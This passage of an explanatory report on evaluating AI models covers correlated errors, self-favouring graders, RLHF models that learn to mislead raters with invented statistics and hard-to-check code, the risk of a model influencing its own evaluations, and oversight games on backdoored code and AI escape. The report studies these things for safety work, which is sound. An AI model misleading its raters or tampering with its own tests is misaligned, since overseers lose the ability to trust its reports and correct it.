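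Those models are now old, but newer ones also make similar mistakes. Chen tested 15 models from nine developers in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Errors had an average correlation of 0.46 between models from different developers on a mix of easier tests, and 0.38 on a harder one. The figures for models from the same developer were 0.53 and 0.40. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs.

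A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so some of those 17 problems may be faulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates, tested this explanation on its own questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so most of the shared error in that study was real.

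When models share mistakes, voting helps much less than one would expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of models is worth when the models share errors. Nine models from seven developers labeled 1,000 sentence pairs, judging whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Since *k* judges with a correlation of *ρ* are worth *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones, this panel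 was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9% of the time, which would almost never happen with independent judges of that accuracy. Models that agree are still usually right, as in the MMLU audit, but their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be. People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings. However, Kohli also found only about two effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

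How much two models' errors overlap also depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90. But when *CogGym* (2026) compared models' judgments with people's in various psychology experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. Evaluators therefore have to measure the overlap on the kind of work they want checked.

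### Graders that favor their own kind

A grader that shares a model's mistakes also tends to overrate that model. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had missed. The overrating was worst for models from the grader's own developer.

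Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 others on open-ended questions without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. Across all the graders, models more similar to the grader got higher scores, with a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader, after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. Excluding a grader's own answers from a leaderboard is therefore not enough, because the grader also tends to overrate models similar to it.

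*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) measured how much graders favor their own answers to medical questions. Eight models each ranked all eight models' answers. On average, a grader placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other graders placed it. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. Part of the gap arises because the other graders also promoted their own answers, which pushed the rest down. If all eight did this equally, each moved its own answer up by about 1.07 positions. That is still a large effect, because the middle five models' average ranks were within 1.25 positions of each other.

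Epoch AI likewise found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, reports it in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen.

However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, reports no strong tendency for graders to pass responses from their own model family more often. This may be because deciding whether a response is unsafe depends less on taste than ranking eight competent medical answers does.

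### Answers selected because they persuade

The tested model can also learn to exploit human raters' weaknesses. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favors outputs that a reward model predicts people will rate highly, as CriticGPT's training does. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers, 70% of wrong answers that include a quotation and 30% of wrong answers that don't. A model that can't work out the right answer can still raise its chance of approval from 30% to 70% by adding a quotation, even an invented one.

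*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, using two small models with 7 billion parameters each. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two training signals. One was learned from ratings of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how raters in a pilot study had checked programs.

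Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers to questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
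|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. In the first case, raters did worse than chance. Raters used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not being lazy.

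The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. One invented statistics that a rater cited as a reason to agree. The models' programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

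As a control, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, so the imperfect training signal probably caused the problem. The experiment used weak models and hurried, unassisted raters, so its figures don't apply to current systems. But a model trained to win any checker's approval, including an AI grader's, has the same incentive to mislead.

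Even without training, a developer who fixes everything one grader flags is left with the faults that grader missed. If two graders each miss 10% of all faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second grader will miss 55% of the remaining faults.

### Developers who use a model to evaluate itself

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that it used the model extensively to debug the software for the model's own evaluations, fix problems and analyze the results under time pressure. It acknowledges that a model with harmful aims could influence the tests meant to measure it, although it did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It also warns that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

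An unintentional mistake in such code can distort scores substantially. Chen's first grading program identified a model's answer by its first letter, which misread models that wrote long answers. Correcting the program changed one model's accuracy by 26 points and the average model's by five. If the tested model had written the program, it might well have designed it for answers like its own, and nothing in its score would have given anyone a reason to look for the mistake.

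*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes another way this kind of help can go wrong. Song used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run part of an experiment and write up the results in the same session. A later audit found that 92% of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that the findings were the reviewer's unedited output and excluded the run.

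According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, most of the card is Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and outside testers had only days. The card also describes trials with human participants and a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, none of whom thought that Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with the company's own assessment. Outside tests are most useful when the testers also bring their own grading software, because otherwise faults in the developer's software can affect their results too.

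### Which remedies help

Using a checker from another developer is easy, but the correlations above suggest the benefit is modest. If missed faults were as correlated as the wrong answers from Chen's models, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss 4.6% to 5.8% of them if they came from the same developer, and 4.4% to 5.1% if they came from different developers.

Song's experiment on reviewing is more encouraging. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude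 reviewing its own work.

Evaluators might do better to choose checker models by measured differences between their responses than by which company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts using a text compressor, which saves more space on two texts that are organized alike. The pairs of models whose responses were organized least alike had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning had no such association. The researchers have not tested whether a panel of dissimilar models judges better.

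Human spot checks bring in a different source of error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. This suggests that a second person adds more than a second model, but the figures do not measure how much people's errors overlap with the model's, which is what matters for a spot check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues warn that spot checks may fail on a model trained to win people's approval, because the developers who do the checks are people too. They could detect the problem on their reading task because readers without a time limit had already established the right answers. Spot checkers should therefore have more expertise or much more time than the raters whose approval was used to train the model.

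Planted errors let evaluators measure the overlap directly. If two checkers review answers with 200 planted errors and each misses 20, about two errors should get past both if their misses are independent. If 11 do, the correlation is 0.5 and the second checker adds much less than its own score suggests. The planted errors have to resemble the tested model's real mistakes. A person may plant errors that any model would notice, but shared mistakes seem right to models. Real mistakes that users or experts discovered later make a better test.

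Persuasive writing cannot change the result of running a program, but if the same model writes the program and its tests, both can contain the same mistake. Suppose a model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Its function counts two days from February 28 to March 1, 1900, its test checks for two, and the test passes. To catch the error, somebody has to take the expected answer from another source, such as a 1900 calendar.

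## Evaluating models when nobody has the answer key

For an unsolved problem, evaluators have no outside source like the 1900 calendar to check an answer against. They can have models critique one another's answers, or ask experts to confirm an answer that a model has found. They can also restrict a test to problems whose solutions a program can check, look for contradictions between a model's answers, or estimate the model's accuracy from what specialists can rule out. None of these methods guarantees as much as a correct answer key.

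### Models that attack one another's answers

Marro and colleagues designed a protocol called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for the conditions in which ordinary testing fails. It counts an answer as correct if no other model proves a specific flaw in it. A critique can be of three types:

- Incorrectness: the answer contains a specific error, such as a step that a counterexample refutes.
- Ill-posedness: the question itself is faulty, for instance because two readings of it lead to different answers.
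- Obscurity: the answer skips or blurs so much that nobody can check it with reasonable effort.

The third type keeps a model from winning with an answer that is merely impenetrable. The protocol works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for flaws in both. A single upheld critique of any type removes the question.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain.
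4. The question's author accepts each answer or writes a critique of it. The two models can then debate the critique for up to five turns each.
5. The models not involved in the dispute vote on it. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides.

The answerer wins if the author accepts the answer or the critique fails. The author wins if the answerer gives up or the critique succeeds.

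In one dispute, a model's answer gave the trace norm as the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues (numbers that characterize an operator). The critique pointed out that the trace norm is the sum of their absolute values. For eigenvalues of 3 and 4, the answer's formula gives 5 and the critique's gives 7. Anyone can look up which formula is right without checking the rest of the answer. The answering model conceded, and five of the six judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 explained that the critique was valid but then voted to reject it, so the dispute went to a person.

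To turn wins and losses into scores, Marro and colleagues fit the formula

P(answerer wins) = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>).

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If an answerer with β = 2 faces an author with α = 0.5 and a slightly harder question than usual, with δ = 0.5, the answerer's chance of winning is σ(1), or 73%. With β = 0, it would be σ(−1), or 27%. A program finds the values that best fit all the results, so nobody has to label the questions by difficulty.

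The question author's score combines two skills, writing hard questions and finding errors in answers. When an answer survives, the recorded result is the same whether the question was easy or the author missed an error. Marro and colleagues therefore use one number for both skills and treat only β as a measure of general ability.

### How much the rankings prove

Marro and colleagues tested the protocol on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model had up to five tries at writing a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, but only 271 of the 352 questions were valid. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area, while GPT-3.5 produced one in only eight. People with a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours adjudicating disputes.

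The answerer scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' results in three mathematics contests. These correlations are high partly because the models fall into two groups. On one of the contests, the four strong models scored 89% to 96% and the four weak ones 6% to 20%. A ranking that put the strong group first and ordered the models randomly within each group would have an average correlation of 0.76. Better evidence is that scores fitted to some of the questions correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for always predicting the more common result.

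Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the models in turn. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1, even when GPT-3.5 was the adjudicator. They conclude that a judge can reliably rule on narrow claims about the work of much stronger models. But the experiment barely tests this, because the panel of models had already settled most disputes. Only 44 disputes about answers and 17 about questions reached a person. An adjudicator who got all 44 answer disputes wrong would have changed about 2% of the 1,897 results behind the ranking.

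In another check, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the reference. By that standard, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but 95% of its critiques were right. They infer that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the F1 scores they report imply that the 95% doesn't include answers GPT-3.5 rightly accepted, so it is apparently the share of GPT-3.5's reported flaws that GPT-5.4 confirmed. If so, the figure doesn't show how many flaws GPT-3.5 missed.

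An answer that survives every attack can still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found 4.2% incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. The low rate for strong models is only partly reassuring, because two models that make the same mistake give compatible answers.

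The human rulings were not fully independent of AI either, since the adjudicators could use any tool, including language models. The experiment covered only mathematics, with sample questions that resemble exercises from a graduate course. It shows that the protocol can rank models without an answer key, but not that it works on material people can't understand. The method also needs errors that someone can demonstrate in isolation, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that many subjects don't have them. One practical advantage over a fixed test is that evaluators can run stronger critics on the old questions and correct the results.

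### Questions that people want answered

Every question in this protocol has an author whose own answer survived, so an existing model can apparently already answer it, as with ASK-E. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead collected questions that nobody had answered. It started with about three million unanswered posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Rules about age, views and votes, such as a minimum age of two years, reduced these to 33,916. AI models then removed questions that seemed vague, subjective or too easy, which left 7,685, and human reviewers chose 500 of those. Many are about mathematics or science, but some involve tasks like identifying a science fiction book from part of its plot.

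An AI validator screens each answer before experts look at it. A model first reads the answer and infers the question. If the inferred question doesn't match the real one, the answer fails. The model then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each check three times, and one negative verdict is enough to reject the answer.

By September 2025, 144 of the 500 questions had at least one answer that passed the validator. People, including some who had originally asked the questions, had checked answers to 91 of these and found correct ones for 10. The best model, o3-pro, gave passing answers to 75 questions (15%), and four of its 46 checked answers were right. The true success rate may be somewhat higher, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones, so a larger share of them had been checked. Many of the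 wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the validator missed because it could not search the web.

The validator had done better on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, where 31% of the answers it passed were right. Much of the difference may be because models solve so few of the unanswered questions. On the exam, the validator passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 130 of 1,000 answers are right, it passes about 44 right answers and 96 wrong ones, so 31% of the passed answers are right. If only 20 are right, it passes about seven right answers and 108 wrong ones, and the share falls to 6%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence on harder questions, even if the validator is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

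Rejection is weak evidence too, since the validator rejected two-thirds of the correct answers on the exam. Evaluators also can't confidently rank models by pass rate. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six different validators, four of the models came first at least once. They therefore rank models only by the answers that people have confirmed. Such an answer is as trustworthy as the expert who confirmed it, but experts must check each new answer. A success may also be weak evidence that a model can make discoveries, since some questions remain unanswered only because few people have tried them.

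### Problems whose solutions a program can check

For some open problems, the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. To check a proposed grid, a program only has to compare its 222,778 pairs of rows. Finding one is a problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that had 50 problems in July 2026. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution and credited three people and Claude.

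A program can confirm that a grid works, but a model's failure to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that probably between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the programs could accept. Even a perfect model would therefore fail some of them, and nobody knows which. The programs can also be faulty, so Epoch AI tests them on similar problems with known solutions. It still had to remove two problems because their programs might have rejected correct solutions, and a third because its solution may be too large to check.

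*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. Some require an object with certain properties, and others require one that beats a published record. The largest group requires an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate as a decimal, such as an integral that is about 1.77425. A program compares the value of the proposed formula with the known value to as many as 20 digits.

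Even such a close match doesn't prove that a formula is correct. The number e<sup>π√163</sup> isn't a whole number, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two are identical when rounded to 20 digits. Wang and colleagues call a matching formula a high-confidence conjecture until somebody proves it. They also need an AI checker to reject "formulas" that hide a numerical calculation of the decimal, which brings back some of the problems of AI graders. This caution is unnecessary for an object that has the required properties or beats a record, provided the checking program is correct.

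Most models solved under 10% of the problems. Wang and colleagues identified six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol, that answer open questions or improve on published records.

### What a formal proof proves

Most open problems call for a proof of a general statement, not an object. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires models to prove or disprove each of its 68 conjectures in Lean. A model can earn the point for a false conjecture by disproving it.

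Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the others resolved none. In further attempts that brought the total cost to over $220,000, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more. One of the three, which it disproved, was Paul Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum.

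The program that checks the proofs is designed to guard against cheating by the model. It accepts a proof only if the proof establishes exactly the statement in a trusted copy, adds no assumptions, and passes a fresh check by Lean's core. Without these precautions, a model could make the conjecture trivially true by redefining one of its terms.

But the trusted copy may itself be wrong. One of the 68 conjectures, by Erdős and Ernst Straus, states that for every whole number *n* above 2, the fraction 4/*n* is the sum of three different fractions of the form 1/*x*, where each *x* is a positive whole number. Suppose whoever wrote the Lean version forgot the word "positive". For odd *n*, a model could then use the identity

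4/*n* = 1/((*n* − 1)/2) + 1/((*n* + 1)/2) − 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)/4).

For *n* = 5, this gives 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/30 = 4/5. Even values of *n* are also easy. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and the real conjecture would remain open.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public library of such statements, distinguishes three sources of error. The person writing the Lean version may mistranslate a clear statement, for example by leaving out the word "positive". The original may also lack a detail, or it may not be what its author intended. These last two errors are harder to fix because fixing them requires knowing the mathematics as well as Lean.

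*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which the original problem statement was vague. In January 2026, the AI system Aristotle proved one version of the problem in Lean, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had meant that version. Lean could check a proof of any version, but people had to decide which one was worth proving. Participants in an online forum agreed on which version to count as the problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro helped extend the argument to it.

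In FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from the Formal Conjectures library, and an AI pipeline wrote the other 18. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, reviewed those 18. Burnham acknowledges that the team members are not Lean experts, that errors may remain, and that they were seeking further review. AI can help with reviewing too. The library's maintainers regularly run AI provers on their statements and revise any that a run shows to be faulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives prompts that tell a model to look for one type of fault at a time, report only clear errors, and mark doubtful cases for review.

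A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that a written version of the argument is correct. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle translated it into Lean. The mathematicians later found a gap in the draft, which puzzled them because Lean had accepted the formal proof. When they translated that proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with a valid one. The theorem was true, but anyone who trusted the draft because Lean had accepted the formal proof would have learned a wrong argument.

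Formal proof is also expensive. According to Burnham, an OpenAI model's resolution of the Erdős unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that the Lean library lacked. A model that fails one of these tasks may therefore have found a correct argument but run out of money while formalizing it. Still, unchecked proofs can be very unreliable. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a DeepMind project in which only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct".

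### Looking for contradictions

Two contradictory answers show that a model has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which one is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this idea to strong models. Mirroring a chess position from left to right doesn't change who is winning once neither side can castle, but a superhuman chess engine sometimes gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's history.

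A contradiction can also show the minimum size of a model's error. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2035. Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so the right probability for 2035 cannot be lower than the one for 2030. At least one of the forecasts must therefore be off by five points or more. If both were off by less, the right probability would be above 65% for 2030 and below 65% for 2035, which is impossible.

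Evaluators can run thousands of such checks with little effort, because they only need to know how the answers should relate to one another. But a model can pass them all and still be useless. For example, a model that gives every event a 50% chance is consistent about deadlines, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Training a model to pass consistency checks may also just make its mistakes agree with one another. Passing is therefore only weak evidence of accuracy, although a failed check does prove that there is an error somewhere.

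### Ruling out one option at a time

Sometimes an expert can't give the right answer but can reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such exclusions to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Suppose each medical case has four possible diagnoses, each from a different specialty. The evaluators choose one of the four specialists at random for each case and ask only whether the diagnosis from that specialty is correct. If the specialist says yes, the evaluators know the correct diagnosis. If the specialist says no, they know only one wrong diagnosis, which is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones.

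Let *A* be the model's accuracy on the cases with an exclusion. When the model is right, it never picks the excluded option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and the specialist has excluded that same option a third of the time. So

share of cases in which the model picks the excluded option = (1 − *A*)/3.

If that share is 10%, then 1 − *A* = 3 × 10% = 30%, and the model's accuracy is 70%. With *K* options instead of four, the 3 becomes *K* − 1.

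An exclusion, which rules out one wrong option, carries less information than a known right answer, so evaluators need more exclusions to measure accuracy equally well. By Yin and colleagues' formula, if a model has 70% accuracy on four-option questions, evaluators need about 386 exclusions to match the precision of 100 known right answers. If it has 20% accuracy on 16-option questions, they need about 7,100.

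The excluded option has to be chosen at random from the wrong ones. If specialists instead ruled out the most obviously wrong option, and the model picked that option only 2% of the time, the formula would put the model's accuracy at 94%, even if the true figure was 70%. Specialists' mistakes also distort the estimate. If 2% of the excluded options are actually right, a model with 70% accuracy picks the excluded option about 11.2% of the time, and the estimate falls to 66%.

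Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from existing answer keys rather than using specialists, which let them compare the estimates with the real scores. On medical exam questions, three estimates, each from 300 exclusions, averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's score with the full key. On mathematics questions, the three estimates varied widely and averaged 48.4%, against a real score of 44.2%.

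These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that specialists can reliably reject options in cases that none of them could solve. A cardiologist might wrongly rule out a rare heart disease because its symptoms are unusual. The method also requires that one of the options be correct and that each fall within some specialist's field. Both conditions are plausible for a diagnosis but not for a research plan. Even when the method works, it estimates how often a model is right but doesn't identify which of its answers to trust.

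## Amplification: splitting an evaluation into parts people can judge

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and the person combines the answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant for harder questions. Splitting a question lets people judge its parts even if nobody can judge the whole, just as a cardiologist can settle one part of a diagnosis by ruling out heart disease.

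### The training loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person could ask copies of a model which design costs less, which is more useful and what might go wrong with each. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts.

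The process is a loop:

1. The person receives a question and writes subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to predict that answer from the question alone.
5. The person starts again with the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would conclude. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

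Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing tasks, using a program in place of the person. In one task, a table sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to find where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves. The program splits the question of where an item is after 32 moves into where it is after 16 and where an item starting from there is after 16 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. The program demonstrated only 6,000 to 24,000 splits per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of questions with correct answers. These results show that the loop can work when somebody already knows a perfect way to split the task, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split real questions.

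### Assistants trained on easier evaluations

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a closely related method called recursive reward modeling. People first train assistants on evaluations they can judge themselves. The assistants then help people rate work on a harder task, and people train the next model on those ratings. For example, a person rating a fantasy novel written by a model could use assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of amplification that trains models on ratings instead of combined answers.

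Both methods could apply to all three jobs in an evaluation:

| Job | Amplification | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a question | A person asks copies of a model for a draft, a solution and possible misreadings, and assembles the item. The model learns to write whole items. | Assistants trained to spot ambiguous wording help people rate a question writer's drafts. |
| Checking an answer key | A person has copies check each step of the rationale, then rules on the key. The model learns to predict the ruling. | Assistants trained to check single steps help people rate a model that audits whole keys. |
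| Grading an answer | A person has copies examine parts of the answer, then gives a grade. The model learns to grade whole answers. | Assistants trained to grade short answers help people rate a grader of long reports. |

Ordinary assisted evaluation lacks this recursion. CriticGPT helped contractors judge code, but McAleese and colleagues did not use those assisted judgments to train a critic for code beyond CriticGPT's ability. Recursive critique has several levels, but its raters judge critiques of a whole answer instead of answers to smaller questions.

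Recursion also requires a stronger assumption, that judgment stays sound at every level. Evaluators can check one round of assistance against experts. After several rounds, they rely on assistants trained with the help of earlier assistants, and there may be no experts able to check the results. Leike and colleagues compare the hoped-for guarantee to a proof by induction. If the first assistant is trustworthy, and every trustworthy assistant leads to a trustworthy successor, then all of them are trustworthy. If one step fails, the guarantee no longer holds for any assistant after it.

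### A research report in four parts

Suppose a model writes a report on whether a town should pay for home visits to prevent falls among its 5,000 residents over 75. It recommends the visits, and a rater splits the report as follows:

| Part | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | In a trial, visits cut the share of people who fell within a year from 30% to 24%. | Open the trial. |
| Factual claims | The town has 5,000 residents over 75. Treating a fall costs $4,000, and the visits would cost $1 million. | Look up the figures. |
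| Calculation | Six percent of 5,000 is 300 people spared a fall, which saves $1.2 million. | Redo the arithmetic. |
| Inference | The visits save more than they cost, so the town should pay for them. | Ask whether the conclusion follows. |

All four parts pass. But the trial enrolled only people who had already had a fall, and 15% of the town's older residents fall in a year. If the visits reduce that share by a fifth, as they did in the trial, they prevent 150 people from falling and save $600,000, so the town loses $400,000. The report describes the trial correctly and the arithmetic is right, but the trial's figure doesn't apply to this town.

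Another subquestion, whether the people in the trial resemble the town's residents, would catch the mistake, but somebody has to think of asking it. A report with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that might not fit together, and some mistakes involve three or more parts. Omissions are even harder to catch, because every part of a report can be correct even if the report leaves out a second trial that found no benefit.

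Leike and colleagues say that the split must cover every aspect, because a model trained on the ratings may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates. They suggest having one assistant propose the split and another look for what it omits. Subtask delegation failed on the suspicious-assistant transcripts because of such an omission, and Xu and colleagues suggest always including the step that determines the final answer.

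### Summarizing whole novels

An early large test with people used book summaries, which raters can judge but rarely have time to. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. The model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so they built each summary in stages:

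1. A program cuts the book into about 200 passages, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the result.
3. The process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains, typically after three rounds of joining.

For training, people wrote sample summaries or chose the better of two at various points in this tree. They compared each summary only with the text directly below it, either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries. Reading and summarizing a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

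Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but human summaries were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

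The full-book summaries also scored much lower than the summaries at any single stage. A summary can be faithful to the earlier summaries it was written from and still repeat their mistakes, so a rater who sees only one stage will approve it. Raters agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is evidence against the assumption that judgment stays sound at every level, at least with a model as weak as GPT-3.

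In summarizing a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a marriage proposal when a man had asked for the heroine's hand in a dance. The chapter makes this clear, but the model saw only the passage. Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the original text when a summary is confusing, which could catch a mistake like this. It would help less with a resentment that builds up through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary, because a rater judging a higher-level summary would see nothing odd and have no reason to check the book.

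### Chains of overseers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight holds up as the overseen model gets stronger. They were interested in nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. They measured general ability by Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead wins about 10 games in 11. Models then played four games against each other, one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight:

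| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that another model has sabotaged a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

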